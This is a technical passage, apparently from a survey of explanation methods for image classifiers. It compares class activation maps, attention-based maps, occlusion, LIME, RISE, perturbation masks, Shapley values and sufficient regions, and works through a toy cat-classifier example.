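All of these methods need access to the network itself, so none of them works on a classifier that can only be reached through a web service returning labels or scores. Gradients, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients need only the derivatives of a score with respect to the image. Guided backpropagation, relevance propagation and DeepLIFT also require changes to the backward pass, and the last two need the activity of the network's internal units. Running time is rarely an obstacle, since even 300 passes are manageable for a single picture, though they add up over a large collection.

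For the cat, the choice of method changes the explanation completely. The table gives the attributions for the left ear, right ear and whiskers, in that order, along with the sentence an explanation generator could reasonably write from those numbers alone.

| Method | Passes through the network | Attributions | Likely sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient; gradient × input | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.5 | "It is a cat because of its whiskers." |
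| SmoothGrad | about 50 of each | almost exactly 0, 0, 0.5 | the same |
| Guided backpropagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.5 or 1, 1, 0.5 | whiskers alone, or mainly the ears |
| Integrated gradients | 20 to 300 of each | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | "Both ears and the whiskers counted equally." |
| Relevance propagation | 1 forward, 1 backward | 0, 0, 0.5; 0, 0, 1.5; or 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | depends on the network's construction and the treatment of constants |
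| DeepLIFT | 2 forward, 1 backward | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | "Both ears and the whiskers counted equally." |

The whiskers sentence reads well but is wrong about two thirds of the score. A generator cannot detect this from the attributions alone. If the evidence record also held the scores of the image and the baseline, the generator could check the attributions against the difference and find that they sum to 0.5 instead of 1.5. That check would not catch $(0, 0, 1.5)$, which is a worse attribution but has the correct sum.

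The sentence about equal shares is a fair summary of $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, but it could easily mislead a reader. Removing the whiskers would lower the cat score by half a point, while removing one ear would leave it unchanged and removing both would lower it by a whole point. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address interactions between features, and three separate numbers cannot express that either ear would do. The same limits apply when the methods work on units inside the network instead of pixels. For example, Wojciechowski and colleagues pick channels for their text by relevance propagation, and Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2025), in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features*, pick them by integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros and 100 steps.

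## Coarse maps from inner layers: class activation maps and attention

All the methods so far trace the class score back to individual pixels. Other methods stop at one of the last layers and draw the map from the values there. Such a map is blurry, but it usually separates one class from another much better than a pixel map does.

### Why the late layers, and why the blur

Deeper layers of a convolutional network detect more complex patterns on a smaller grid. A typical network halves the grid's width and height five times, from 224 × 224 to 7 × 7. By then one channel may respond to ears and another to wheels, and the position of a large value still shows roughly where the ear or wheel was. In many older networks the next layers are fully connected, so every output draws on every cell and the positions get mixed together. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, therefore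 expect the last convolutional layers to offer the best compromise between meaning and position. The earlier the layer they drew maps from, the less well the highlights matched the object.

A 7 × 7 map contains 49 numbers for an image of 50,176 pixels. Software commonly enlarges the map by bilinear interpolation, which gives each pixel a weighted average of the nearest cells. A single bright cell becomes a soft blob about 64 pixels across, whether the evidence was a whole face or a logo 10 pixels wide. Interpolation produces the blob's smooth edge, which can be mistaken for the outline of an object. The cell's value also depends on more of the image than the 32 × 32 pixel square it represents. An evidence record that gives the peak as pixel (118, 74) is therefore far too precise. It would be better to record the cell and the grid size.

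Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, ran into this problem with GoogLeNet, a convolutional network with a 7 × 7 final grid. They removed several late layers to get a 14 × 14 grid. The altered network was worse at naming the class, but the share of pictures in which its first guess had the wrong class or a badly placed box fell from 60.1% to 56.4%. They attribute the original network's poor result to its coarse grid. That is plausible, but they also added a convolutional layer, so the grid was not the only difference.

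### Class activation mapping

Zhou and colleagues' method, class activation mapping (CAM), relies on a particular way of ending a network. Global average pooling reduces each feature map to its average, and one weighted sum of these averages gives each class score:

$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c \left( \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}^k \right) = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

$A_{ij}^k$ is the value of channel $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$, $Z$ is the number of cells, and $w_k^c$ is the weight that connects channel $k$ to class $c$. Since everything here is addition and multiplication by constants, the sums can change places. The inner sum on the right then belongs to a single cell, and CAM uses it as the map:

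$$M_{ij}^c = \sum_k w_k^c A_{ij}^k$$

The average of the cells equals the class score. (Zhou and colleagues omit the division by $Z$, so their cells sum to the score.) Class activation maps therefore share the completeness property of integrated gradients, but over cells of the last grid and without a baseline or path.

CAM requires rebuilding and retraining any network that has a different ending. Zhou and colleagues did this for three networks, which usually lowered classification accuracy by one or two percentage points. With five guesses per picture, CAM on the rebuilt GoogLeNet failed to locate the object in 43.0% of ImageNet's validation pictures, compared with 50.6% for the plain gradient map on the original GoogLeNet.

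### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted the same kind of map without rebuilding anything. Their method, Grad-CAM, replaces the trained weight with an average of derivatives:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z} \sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A_{ij}^k}, \qquad L^c = \text{ReLU}\left( \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k \right)$$

Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. If a network ends in global average pooling, every derivative in channel $k$ equals $w_k^c / Z$, so Grad-CAM's map before the ReLU is CAM's map multiplied by a constant. Many common networks, including ResNets and DenseNets, end this way.

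A coarse map can be useful. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using pictures from an image search. On a more balanced test set it reached only 82% accuracy, and the Grad-CAM maps highlighted faces and hair. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, a retrained network reached 90%, and in their examples its maps highlighted white coats, stethoscopes and short sleeves. A coarse map is enough to tell a face from a coat, though telling a hairstyle from the face below it might take finer resolution.

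For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the enlarged map, which separates the classes, by a guided backpropagation map, which adds sharp lines. They call the result Guided Grad-CAM. They showed 43 crowdworkers maps, each made for one of the two kinds of object in a photograph, and asked which kind it was. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with guided backpropagation alone. The better result is still only modestly above the roughly 50% that guessing would presumably give.

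### The missing evidence against the class

The ReLU at the end of Grad-CAM discards every cell with a negative total. A network with two channels and a 2 × 2 grid shows what this does. Suppose the first channel responds to cat ears and the second to dog collars, and for one picture their feature maps are

$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

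The averages are 1 and 0.5. If the weights for "cat" are 2 and −1, the cat score is $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. There are four cells, so the Grad-CAM weights are a quarter of these, 0.5 and −0.25. The weighted sum and the final map are

$$\begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix} \quad \xrightarrow{\ \text{ReLU}\ } \quad \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

The sum on the left is 1.5, the cat score. The map on the right sums to 2 and no longer shows the collar. A generator that receives this map can write that the picture is a cat because of something in the upper left, but it has no basis for adding "despite something in the lower right that counted against it". If the record also contained the score, the extra 0.5 would reveal that something was missing, but people normally rescale the map to run from 0 to 1 before they display it, which hides the difference.

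Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU because they wanted only the features that raise the score, and they expected negative cells to belong to other objects. In one of their tests, boxes drawn from the maps failed on 59.7% of pictures with the ReLU and 75.0% without it. Leaving out the collar is right when the goal is to draw a box around the cat. But the collar still lowered the cat score, and the box test does not count its omission as an error.

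The simplest remedy is to save the signed sum before the ReLU. Selvaraju and colleagues suggest a second map with the gradients negated, which in the example has 0.5 in the lower right and zeros elsewhere. They call it a counterfactual explanation because removing what it highlights should make the network more confident in the class. The two maps should be rescaled together. If they are rescaled separately, each peaks at 1, and the collar looks as strong as the ears although its effect is a quarter as large.

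### Four changes to the recipe

Most later class activation methods keep the weighted sum of feature maps and change only how they compute the weights, as Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *TextCAM*, which attaches words to these maps.

*Grad-CAM++* (2017) is meant for pictures with several objects of the same class. Grad-CAM averages derivatives over the whole grid, so a channel that matters in only a few cells can get a small weight, and a second, smaller cat may appear only faintly in the map. Grad-CAM++ builds each weight from the positive derivatives only, with a separate factor for each cell. This makes negative evidence harder to recover. In the example, the collar channel has no positive derivatives, so its weight is zero and it is missing even from the sum before the ReLU.

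Score-CAM, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids gradients because they can be noisy or vanish through saturation. It enlarges each channel's feature map to the size of the picture, uses it as a mask to darken everything outside the channel's active area, and runs the classifier on the masked picture. The classifier's confidence in the class becomes the channel's weight, so a layer with 512 channels needs 512 extra runs. If that confidence is a probability, the weight can't be negative, and the collar would appear on the map as weak evidence *for* the cat.

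Finer-CAM (2025) explains the difference between the class score and the score of a similar class, rather than the class score alone, so features common to both largely cancel. If an ear adds 2 points to "tabby cat" and 1.8 to "tiger cat", it adds only 0.2 to the difference. The map then shows which parts of the image favor one class over the other, such as husky over shih-tzu.

HiResCAM corrects an error in Grad-CAM that the averaging causes. Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, consider networks in which a single fully connected layer follows the last feature maps, with a separate weight for every cell. Take one feature map and its weights for a class:

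$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score is $6 - 2 = 4$, so the upper right cell counts against the class. Grad-CAM averages the weights to 1 and returns $A$ itself, where that cell is as bright as the one that supplied the evidence. HiResCAM multiplies each value by its own derivative before adding up the channels:

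$$L^c_{\text{HiRes}} = \sum_k \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial A^k} \odot A^k = \begin{bmatrix} 6 & -2 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

A class activation map is gradient × input applied to an inner layer. Only a weighted sum lies between the feature maps and the score, so saturation cannot affect this step, and the map's cells add up to the score, apart from any constant term.

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM shows which cells raised the score, but only for the last convolutional layer of networks with this ending. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM all produce the same map if the network uses global average pooling, as a standard ResNet does, so Draelos and Carin had to modify a ResNet and a DenseNet to compare them. Neither Grad-CAM nor HiResCAM has a guarantee for networks with several fully connected layers, such as the older VGG networks. The proof also does not show which pixels gave a cell its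 value.

For the two modified networks, the paper reports a distance of zero between HiResCAM's maps and the locations the networks used. This follows from the proof and is not an experimental finding, so the comparison with people is more informative. Draelos and Carin had five crowdworkers compare each of 250 pairs of maps. For most classes, the workers more often judged Grad-CAM's map bigger, rounder and more focused on the object. For sofas, they judged Grad-CAM's map more focused in 80% of answers and HiResCAM's in 13%. Grad-CAM's maps also overlapped slightly better with the objects' true outlines. Grad-CAM was therefore more plausible, despite being less faithful. On chest scans, its wider spread can be harmful. In two examples of lung abnormalities, HiResCAM highlighted the lungs, while Grad-CAM highlighted the heart and body wall.

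### Attention weights in transformers

Each layer of a vision transformer runs self-attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. Each head gives every token a list of weights, adding up to 1, for how much it draws from each token. With 196 patches, the class token's weights for the patches form a 14 × 14 grid. People often display this grid, called raw attention, as if it were a ready-made explanation.

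Raw attention is not an attribution, because a weight measures how much information a token takes in, not how that information changes the score. Suppose the class token gives a patch of wall a weight of 0.7 and a cat's ear a weight of 0.3. Per unit of weight, the wall's information changes the cat score by −1 and the ear's by 4, so their contributions are −0.7 and 1.2. Raw attention ranks the wall first, although the wall lowered the score. The weights are also the same for every class, so in a picture of a cat and a dog, both classes get the same map. *AnswerMap* (2026) cites a study of language models by Jain and Wallace in which very different attention weights led to the same prediction.

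Raw attention in the last layer also ignores the mixing in earlier layers. **Attention rollout**, which Abnar and Zuidema proposed in 2020, tries to account for it by multiplying the tables of weights together. Each layer also passes a token's old content along unchanged, so the method usually averages the attention table $B_\ell$ with the identity matrix $I$:

$$\hat{B}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}(B_\ell + I), \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{B}_L \cdots \hat{B}_2 \hat{B}_1$$

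For example, suppose that in layer 1 the token for patch 2 attends only to patch 1, and the class token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the class token attends only to patch 2. Raw attention in the last layer then assigns all the weight to patch 2. Rollout assigns 0.25 to each patch and 0.5 to the class token, which better reflects where the information came from. It still doesn't show whether that information raised the cat score, and it assumes an equal split between old and new content.

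**Gradient-weighted attention** brings the class score back in. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) multiply each attention weight by the derivative of the score with respect to that weight, keep the positive products and average them over the heads. They then accumulate the results from layer to layer, starting with $R = I$:

$$\bar{B}_\ell = \frac{1}{H} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{ReLU}\left( \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial B_\ell^h} \odot B_\ell^h \right), \qquad R \leftarrow R + \bar{B}_\ell R$$

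$H$ is the number of heads. The class token's row of $R$ gives the map. For the wall and the ear, the products are −0.7 and 1.2, and the ReLU leaves 0 and 1.2. The ranking is now right and the map depends on the class, but the ReLU has removed the evidence against the cat, as it does in Grad-CAM. According to *AnswerMap*, a 2024 test by Wu and colleagues on vision transformer classifiers ranked this method highest in the gradient-based family but found every method in the family only moderately faithful.

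Some bright spots in attention maps have nothing to do with the part of the image they cover. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023), Darcet and colleagues found that a small share of the patch tokens in several large transformers, around 2% in one model, had vectors roughly ten times as long as the rest. These tokens mostly sat on uniform background and attracted a lot of attention. They carried less information about their own patch than ordinary tokens did but more about the whole image, apparently because the network had learned to reuse uninformative patches as storage.

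An attention map of such a network may therefore highlight a square of empty sky. A text generator would turn this into "because of the sky", even though the token for that square may hold a summary of the dog below. Darcet and colleagues added a few extra tokens, called registers, that correspond to no part of the picture. In networks trained with registers, the long vectors disappeared from the patches and the attention maps became much cleaner. An existing classifier would have to be retrained or replaced to benefit.

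### Maps for vision-language models

A vision-language model takes a picture and a question and writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Each new token has its own score and could have its own map. The maps below explain that model's answer. If such a model is used to explain a separate classifier's output, the maps describe the vision-language model, not the classifier.

*GLIMPSE* (Shen, 2025) extends gradient-weighted attention to whole answers. It gives more weight to heads whose attention falls where the derivatives are positive, and to layers that are deep or have large gradients. It computes a map for every word of the answer and averages the maps, weighting each by the model's confidence in the word and by how closely the word is tied to the question. This takes one backward pass per generated token.

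Shen tested GLIMPSE on Qwen2.5-VL, a 32-billion-parameter model, against maps of where people looked when they answered the same questions. The rank correlation was 0.25. Raw attention and rollout were close to zero. Chefer and colleagues' method reached −0.15 when applied to all layers and 0.17 when applied to only the last 12, which suggests that noise from early layers builds up in deep models. GLIMPSE has a similar weakness without its preference for deep layers, with a correlation of −0.17. That preference is a design choice, and Shen reports the settings that scored best, so the results may somewhat overstate GLIMPSE's advantage over the other methods.

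Shen recognises that agreement with people measures plausibility, and so also removes the highlighted patches and tracks how quickly the model's confidence in its original answer falls. With up to 30% of the patches removed, the normalised area under the confidence curve was 0.62 for GLIMPSE, 0.72 for the best alternative method and 0.59 for the human maps (lower is better). The human maps also beat GLIMPSE at every other setting, although people made them without consulting the model. A capable model probably needs mostly the same parts of a picture as a person does to answer a question, and any map that highlights those parts will score well on this test, whatever its source.

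*AnswerMap* doesn't use attention at all and needs only the probabilities of the model's first answer token. It cuts the picture into $K$ horizontal and $K$ vertical bands, shows the model each band alone and asks whether the thing in question is in it. Each cell of the map is the probability of "yes" for its row times that for its column:

$$M_{ij} = p_i^{\text{row}} \, p_j^{\text{col}}$$

An 8 × 8 map takes 16 queries. Covering one cell at a time (occlusion) takes 65.

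The map was tested in two ways, mainly on Qwen3-VL-4B. The first test had the model point at the object and measured how often the map ranked that point's cell above a random one. The second greyed out the map's top eight cells and counted how many correct answers about text in photographs changed.

| Method | Agreement with the model's pointing (chance 0.5) | Correct answers changed |
|---|---|---|
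| AnswerMap, 8 × 8 | 0.82 | 53% |
| Occlusion | 0.65 | 49% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 0.66 | 37% |
| Raw attention, best layer | 0.38 | 19% |
| Attention rollout | 0.46 | 10% |
| Random | 0.49 | 8% |

Raw attention did worse than chance on the first test, even at the best of the model's 36 layers. Much of the attention went to "sink" tokens, which are irrelevant to the question, so the map hardly changed when the question did. This resembles the problem with background tokens. On three further models, AnswerMap's lead over occlusion in the deletion test was less than one percentage point, and its clearer advantage was that it needed only a quarter as many queries. Neither *AnswerMap* nor *GLIMPSE* compared its method with AttnLRP.

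*AnswerMap* describes reliance on the image as guaranteed by construction. This is true of the map, because the bands differ only in their content, but not of the original answer, which the model gave to a different question while seeing the whole image. The model might recognise a truck in a band but have based its original answer on the snow around it. The deletion test is better evidence of what that answer relied on.

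The multiplication also creates false locations when there are two matching objects. If one truck is in the upper left of a 2 × 2 grid and another is in the lower right, both rows and both columns contain a truck. All four bands might therefore get a "yes" with probability 0.9, which gives every cell of the map a value of $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$. A generator that receives only this map cannot distinguish the two cells with trucks from the two empty ones.

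## Altering the image and measuring the change in score

The most direct way to find out whether a region matters is to change it and run the classifier again. Methods that do this don't need access to inner layers. Most don't need gradients, and those that don't also work on a classifier that returns only scores. However, these methods need hundreds or thousands of runs per image, and they have to fill in whatever they remove.

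### Covering one part at a time

Occlusion is the simplest of these methods. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across a picture and recorded the probability of the correct class at every position. The resulting map shows how far that probability fell when the square covered each part of the picture. In a photograph of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian", and the top label became "tennis ball".

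Zeiler and Fergus also recorded how the square affected the most active channel in a late layer. In a photograph of a car, that channel responded to the lettering, but the classifier's output was most sensitive to the wheel. A very active channel may therefore have little effect on the label.

On the toy cat, whose score is $\min(1,\ \text{left ear} + \text{right ear}) + 0.5 \times \text{whiskers}$, the procedure gives these results:

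| Hidden part | Remaining score | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Left ear | 1.5 | 0 |
| Right ear | 1.5 | 0 |
| Whiskers | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Both ears | 0.5 | 1.0 |

Hiding one part at a time gives $(0, 0, 0.5)$, the same as the gradient, even though occlusion removes a whole ear rather than a trace of it. The zeros correctly show that hiding one ear leaves the score unchanged, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the classifier does not use ears. When a picture contains redundant evidence, a zero on an occlusion map means only that the rest of the picture was enough to produce the same score.

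Evidence that works only in combination causes the opposite error. If the score were the smaller of the two ear values, hiding either ear would lower it from 1 to 0. The two drops would add up to 2, although the original score was only 1.

A larger square might cover both ears at once, but it would blur the map and would not help with evidence at opposite ends of the picture. Trying every pair of positions takes a lot of computation. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) used a 64 × 64 square that moved 8 pixels at a time, which gives 441 positions on a 224 × 224 picture and about 97,000 pairs. The usual solution is to hide random combinations of parts.

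### LIME

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the results of many such random combinations. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, designed it for any classifier, including ones for text. For an image, a segmentation algorithm first divides the picture into superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels. The program then makes many copies with random superpixels greyed out and runs the classifier on each copy. Finally, it looks for the weights $w_j$ that best predict the results from the visible superpixels:

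$$\min_{w} \sum_i \pi_i \left( f(x_i) - w_0 - \sum_j w_j z_{ij} \right)^2, \qquad \pi_i = \exp\left( -\frac{D(x, x_i)^2}{\sigma^2} \right)$$

Here $f(x_i)$ is the classifier's output for copy $i$, and $z_{ij}$ is 1 if superpixel $j$ is visible in that copy and 0 otherwise. $D$ measures the distance between the copy and the original $x$, so copies that resemble the original count for more, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly a copy's weight falls with distance. The fitted weight $w_j$ is the superpixel's attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues keep only a few superpixels, 10 in their photograph example, so that a person can take in the result. Their software defaults to 50 superpixels and 1,000 copies, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019).

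If the cat's two ears and whiskers are the three superpixels, there are eight possible copies. When all eight are weighted equally, the fit gives each part a coefficient of 0.5 and sets the constant $w_0$ to 0.25. LIME gives the ears credit because some of the copies lack both. The fit isn't exact, since it predicts $0.25 + 1.5 = 1.75$ for the complete cat, whose actual score is 1.5.

The choice of $\sigma$ can change this answer considerably. Suppose each hidden part divides a copy's weight by 10. Each ear then gets 0.09, while the whiskers stay at 0.5. As the penalty gets steeper, the result approaches $(0, 0, 0.5)$, because copies that lack both ears hardly count any more. The explanation can therefore change from "ears and whiskers equally" to "whiskers" without any change to the classifier or the picture.

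Random sampling matters too. Four copies are enough to determine four numbers, and two different sets of four give these results:

| Visible parts in the four copies | Scores | Fitted attributions |
|---|---|---|
| all; left ear and whiskers; right ear; both ears | 1.5, 1.5, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0.5 |
| all; whiskers; left ear; right ear | 1.5, 0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |

Both fits match their own four copies perfectly, but in one the ears don't matter and in the other the whiskers don't. Using a thousand copies for 50 superpixels is much safer than using four for three, but 50 superpixels also have far more possible combinations. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the linear model fits the sampled copies and reporting this to the user. The example shows why it is better to test the fit on fresh copies. Repeating the whole procedure with a different random seed is another easy check.

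LIME also cannot correct a bad segmentation. A superpixel that contains both ears gets the full point, which is arguably the clearest answer, but if a superpixel contains an ear and a piece of the wall behind it, the explanation highlights the wall too. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, criticise LIME for depending on the segmentation, since superpixels that are too large bring irrelevant pixels into the explanation. The software's default segmentation algorithm is Quick-Shift, and *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) examines whether replacing it changes the explanations. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) considers this question for document images, where a patch of similar pixels may well be mostly blank paper.

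*LIMEcraft* (2021) reports that image noise and partly covered objects lead to poor superpixels, and lets users draw the regions by hand. This should help a specialist who wants to ask about a particular skin lesion. Hand-drawn regions also make the explanation look more sensible, whatever the classifier relies on, because each region corresponds to something a person recognises.

Some evidence is not confined to any part of the image, so no set of visible and hidden superpixels can represent it. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels sepia-toned pictures "retro".

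### RISE

Petsiuk and colleagues' method, RISE (randomized input sampling for explanation), does without superpixels and without a fitted model. It darkens random parts of the picture and gives each pixel the average score of the copies in which that pixel was visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{1}{N \, \mathbb{E}[M]} \sum_{i=1}^{N} f(I \odot M_i)\, M_i(\lambda)$$

Here $I$ is the image, $M_i$ is the $i$-th of $N$ random masks, and $M_i(\lambda)$ is the mask's value at pixel $\lambda$, between 0 (black) and 1 (fully visible). $\mathbb{E}[M]$ is the average visibility. Each mask starts as a 7 × 7 grid whose cells each have an even chance of being visible. The program then enlarges the grid smoothly and shifts it by a random number of pixels. The grid is coarse because switching pixels individually would create an enormous number of possible masks, and Petsiuk and colleagues also worried that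 such fine speckle could itself disturb the network.

Among the eight combinations for the cat, the copies in which a given ear is visible have an average score of 1.25, as do those in which the whiskers are visible. An irrelevant patch of wall gets 1.0, the average score of all the copies, rather than 0. RISE's values therefore have no natural zero, and only the differences between them are meaningful. If an evidence record contained the raw values, a text generator could write that the wall was 80% as important as an ear.

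The same constant makes the maps noisy. The formula divides by the expected number of masks that show a pixel, not the actual number, so a patch of wall that happens to be visible slightly more often than expected looks slightly too important. With 100 masks, this error is typically about 10% of the wall's value, which is enough to matter when the wall and ear differ by 0.25. With 8,000 masks, it is about 1%. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet50, two common convolutional networks, and still found some maps noisy.

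In one example from Petsiuk and colleagues, ResNet50 labelled a photograph of several sheep as containing both sheep and a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep. They suggest that the training pictures contained few black sheep, which is plausible, but they did not test it.

### Searching for the best mask

Instead of averaging over random masks, a program can search for the one that best explains the score. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest deletion that makes the score collapse:

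$$m^* = \arg\min_{m} \ \lambda \lVert 1 - m \rVert_1 + f_c\left( \Phi(x; m) \right)$$

The mask $m$ is 1 where the picture stays intact and 0 where the method deletes it, and $\Phi(x; m)$ is the altered picture. The first term measures the deleted area, the second is the remaining score for class $c$, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them. A reverse version searches for the smallest region that preserves the score. Both versions use the gradient to improve the mask, usually over 300 steps, so they need more access to the network than LIME or RISE do.

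An unconstrained search soon finds masks that fool the network by adding strange patterns. In one picture, the mask drew swirls along the rim of a cup, and in another it added sharp artefacts to the sky when it should have deleted a pole. These changes reveal the network's weakness to such patterns but don't explain the original label. Fong and Vedaldi therefore use a coarse mask, penalise abrupt changes within it and shift it randomly during the search. As a further check, they simplified the masks with blurring and used them to alter 5,000 pictures with blur, noise and a constant colour. Scores fell quickly with all three.

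For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask surprisingly deleted a spoon and not the jar full of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi covered each by hand and confirmed that the spoon mattered more to the classifier. They then looked through some of the training pictures for the class, where spoons seemed to be more common than jars.

The constant $\lambda$ is awkward because nobody can say how much score a square centimetre of picture is worth. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, remove it by fixing the visible area $a$ in advance and finding the mask of that size with the highest score:

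$$m_a = \arg\max_{m:\ \text{area}(m) = a} f_c\left( \Phi(x; m) \right)$$

The method repeats the search for regions of six sizes, from 5% to 80% of the picture, and reports the smallest region that restores the original score. For a picture of a porcupine, the best 15% alone scored higher than the whole picture, and blurring the best 20% lowered the score about as much as blurring everything.

For 98.45% of ImageNet's validation images, the best mask of a larger size never scored lower than the best mask of a smaller size, up to the size that restores the score. Fong and colleagues conclude that networks mostly accumulate evidence steadily. The result covers only the best region of each size, so adding some other piece of the picture may not raise the score.

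### Shapley values

Occlusion gives an ear no credit because the other ear is still there. If the other ear were already hidden, the same ear would be worth a full point. Shapley values, which come from game theory, settle the matter by averaging over all the circumstances in which a part could appear. The calculation starts from nothing, adds the parts one after another and credits each part with the rise in score at the moment it arrives. The cat has three parts and so six possible orders:

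| Order of arrival | Left ear | Right ear | Whiskers |
|---|---|---|---|
| left, right, whiskers | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| left, whiskers, right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| whiskers, left, right | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| right, left, whiskers | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| right, whiskers, left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| whiskers, right, left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | **0.5** | **0.5** | **0.5** |

Whichever ear arrives first gets the point, and each ear arrives first in half of the orders. For $M$ parts, the general formula groups the orders by the set $S$ of parts already present when part $i$ arrives:

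$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \frac{|S|!\,(M - |S| - 1)!}{M!} \left[ f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S) \right]$$

The result agrees with integrated gradients for this cat, but not in general. When the score was the smaller of two ear strengths, 0.9 and 0.6, integrated gradients credited only the weaker ear. Either ear alone gives a score of zero, so the Shapley values split the 0.6 equally, with 0.3 for each ear.

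Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought these values into general use under the name SHAP (Shapley additive explanations). They prove that only one set of attributions has three properties: the attributions and the starting value add up to the classifier's output, absent parts get zero, and a part's attribution never falls if a change to the model makes that part count for more in every combination. This set is unique only for a fixed definition of "absent". The same picture can have different Shapley values depending on whether absent parts are filled with grey or blurred.

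The main obstacle is the number of runs that exact values require, one for each of the $2^M$ combinations of visible and hidden parts. That is 8 runs for the cat, 1,024 for 10 regions, and about $10^{15}$ for LIME's default of 50 superpixels.

KernelSHAP, one of Lundberg and Lee's approximations, is LIME with different weights. A copy with $s$ of its $M$ parts visible gets the weight

$$\pi(s) = \frac{M - 1}{\binom{M}{s}\, s\, (M - s)}$$

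The weight is infinite when everything or nothing is visible, which forces the fit to be exact in both cases. For the cat, the other six copies all have a weight of 1/3. The fit returns $(0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ with a constant of 0, so it now predicts 1.5 for the complete cat instead of 1.75. LIME gives more weight to copies that resemble the original, whereas KernelSHAP gives a nearly blank copy as much weight as a nearly complete one. With 50 superpixels, a copy with 1 or 49 visible has a weight of 0.02, while one with 25 visible has a weight of about $6 \times 10^{-16}$.

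The fit matches the Shapley values exactly only if it uses every combination. In practice, KernelSHAP samples some of them, and because most copies have tiny weights, it can concentrate on those with larger weights, as *A k-additive Choquet integral-based approach to approximate the SHAP values* (2022) explains. A program could instead average over a random sample of orders. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) reports that regression gave much more accurate estimates than averaging did, but the comparison used small decision trees, not image classifiers.

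Like integrated gradients, Shapley values can't show that either ear would do. Methods that look for whole regions can.

### Sufficient and necessary regions

A region is sufficient if the classifier gives the same label when everything else is hidden. It is necessary if hiding it changes the label. Suppose the toy classifier answers "cat" whenever the score is at least 1. One ear alone is then sufficient. Neither ear is necessary on its own, but the pair is, because hiding both lowers the score to 0.5. The whiskers, the only part that occlusion highlighted, are neither sufficient nor necessary, because they raise the score without affecting the label.

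Chockler and colleagues define an explanation as a minimal sufficient set of pixels, meaning that the set is enough to produce the label and no pixel can be left out. Finding an exact one is impractical, so their program, ReX, approximates it. ReX begins by dividing the picture into four parts (*I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, 2025). It hides different combinations of parts, checks the label each time, and then gives each part a number called its responsibility. A part that is sufficient alone has a responsibility of 1, and a part that needs four others has 1/5 (*You Only Explain Once*, 2023). ReX divides the most responsible parts further and repeats the procedure. Finally, it adds pixels in order of responsibility until the original label returns.

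Each of the cat's ears has a responsibility of 1, so ReX would return one of them, chosen arbitrarily. It would be true to say "this ear alone is enough for the label", but "it is a cat because of its left ear" would again be misleading.

On real pictures, ReX's explanations covered 3 to 5% of the image on average, and less than 1% for one ladybug. Chockler and colleagues prefer small explanations because they have less room for irrelevant pixels. Anyone can also check an explanation by running the classifier once on that region alone, which is not possible with a LIME weight.

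However, the network may have very little confidence in the label when it sees only a tiny sufficient region. Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, give the example of a washbasin that ResNet50 recognised with a confidence of 0.6. The sufficient region kept the label, but with a confidence of 0.04, which can still be the highest value among 1,000 classes. Such a region is enough to produce the label, but it hardly accounts for the network's confidence in the full image.

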